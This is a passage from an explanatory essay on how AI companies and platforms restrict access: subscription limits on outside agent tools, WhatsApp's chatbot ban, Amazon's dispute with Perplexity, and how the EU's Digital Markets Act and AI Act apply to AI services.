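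Governments have also begun to ask for limits on who may build on AI models. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and customers needed clearance from the US government to get early access (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Commercial interest explains little of this decision, since OpenAI was giving up sales. But for developers without clearance, the effect resembled favouritism by OpenAI, because rivals with clearance could start adapting their products sooner.

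### Flat-rate subscriptions and outside tools

An API customer pays for every request, but a subscriber pays a fixed monthly price, which covers the owner's costs only because most subscribers use less than they could. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and a typical subscriber uses $8 of computing. An outside agent that runs through the night on the same plan might use $100. If one subscriber in twenty connects such an agent, the average cost rises to $12.60. If more than about one in eight do, the owner loses money on the plan.

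In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their flat-rate allowance in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can work for long periods unattended. Subscribers who wanted to keep using Claude in these tools had to pay extra. Anthropic said it had not built its subscriptions for that pattern of use. The change did not apply to Anthropic's own products, and its consumer terms cover Claude Code used through a Free, Pro or Max plan.

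Scarce computing power is a real reason to limit use, but a limit on total use would address it whichever tool subscribers used. A limit that depends on the tool also protects Claude Code from competitors. Anthropic could answer that Claude Code wastes less computing power because its engineers can design it to reuse earlier work. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

By contrast, OpenAI's "Sign in with ChatGPT" service lets users connect their accounts, and in some cases those accounts' capabilities, to other companies' products. Only OpenAI's partners can accept a subscriber's allowance, so OpenAI also decides which outside tools benefit. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users agree to share their name, email or photo and, where relevant, their ChatGPT usage with the other company.

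OpenAI keeps wider discretion over add-ons inside ChatGPT. It may remove a custom GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice, and may refuse or remove apps. Customers can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced its usage policies wrongly, but they have far fewer grounds to appeal a removal that OpenAI may make for any reason.

### AI firms on other companies' platforms

AI companies face similar rules when they are the outside developers. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies whose main product on the service is a general-purpose AI chatbot. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left. An airline could still use AI to answer its passengers' questions. OpenAI later drew nearly the same line for its own models, between AI built into someone's service and direct access to an assistant.

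Meta defended its ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp by saying that their message volumes strained a system it had built for businesses to talk to customers. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban there, and the European Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee. A fee can exclude rivals almost as well as a ban if Meta faces no comparable charge for Meta AI, just as a supplier can squeeze the margin of a developer it competes with.

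Online shops are in a similar dispute over agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that logged in to customers' accounts and shopped for them. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which penalises unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent has the customer's permission.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an AI agent is only a tool and not a person, and that Amazon can regulate agents through its terms of use, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The article concludes that the ruling made the anti-hacking law less effective against automated access, and that contracts and bargaining power will now matter more. If an agent is a tool of the person using it, its maker has less reason to fear a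 hacking claim when the agent visits a shop on a customer's behalf. But the shop can still write rules against the agent and block it.

On September 20, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, for unauthorised access. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, which is reasonable because it has to detect fraud. It also stands to lose advertising revenue when an agent goes straight to the cheapest product. By then, Meta had spent months defending its own exclusion of other companies' assistants.

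Reddit closed a free route to its data on May 30, and servers that had used it to connect Claude to Reddit stopped working. The servers used the Model Context Protocol, but a shared protocol doesn't oblige a company to provide access. Reddit has sold access to its data to Google and OpenAI, so it probably closed the free route for a reason similar to OpenAI's for pursuing cut-price resellers.

### The dispute over outside regulation

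Each of these owners decides disputes in which it has a stake, and the European Union has tried to limit that power with its Digital Markets Act. The Act covers large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". It prohibits a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them and from ranking its own products above theirs. Apple, for instance, has to let people in the EU install apps from outside its store.

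Cennamo and Santaló object that the Act treats platforms as markets to be kept "open" and "contestable", and so neglects the work of coordinating many independent firms. If free riding lowers quality as a platform matures, an owner needs the freedom to exclude careless developers and promote good ones. A regulator who treats every exclusion as a barrier to entry would then protect the developers who lower quality. Their console study supports the premise about free riding, but it did not examine any regulation or compare regulated platforms with unregulated ones.

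Supporters of such rules answer that owners cite coordination to shield themselves. An owner knows far more than anyone else about why it refused a developer, and it can usually find a respectable reason. WhatsApp's message volumes and Apple's guideline 2.5.2 both fit this suspicion, since in each case the owner's explanation was plausible but the rule also protected its own business. Supporters need only show that the owner should have to prove its case to somebody, even if coordination has value.

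The Act takes roughly that position on security. A gatekeeper that lets in outside apps may still take measures to protect its devices and operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and it can justify them. This meets part of the objection but does little for ordinary quality, because a dull clone of a puzzle game is not a security threat. Apple can keep the clone out of its own store, but it cannot stop people from installing it from another one. Cennamo and Santaló's concern is therefore strongest where poor products from outside an owner's store still damage its reputation, and weakest where the owner restricts apps for safety and has evidence to support this.

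The obligations that now reach AI services come from several laws:

- The Digital Markets Act applies to ten kinds of service, and AI models are not one of them. It reaches AI features inside services that the Commission has designated, such as Google's search engine and Android. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses.
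- The Act's list does include virtual assistants, which it defines broadly enough to fit a chatbot that takes written requests and gives access to other services. ChatGPT with plugins comes close to that description. OpenAI would have the Act's duties only if the Commission designated it.
- Ordinary competition law applies to any dominant company, without a list. The Commission used it for WhatsApp.
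- The EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models since August 2025 to give the developers who build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Most models with open weights and a free licence are exempt.

The AI Act sets a legal minimum for documentation, a boundary resource that owners once supplied by choice. The duty does not oblige an owner to sell access, keep prices steady or give notice before withdrawing a model. The operator of a router that OpenAI refuses to approve would have to rely on competition law, and would first have to show that OpenAI is dominant. That would be hard while Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies sell models that the same router offers, although the router could also stay in business by offering those models.
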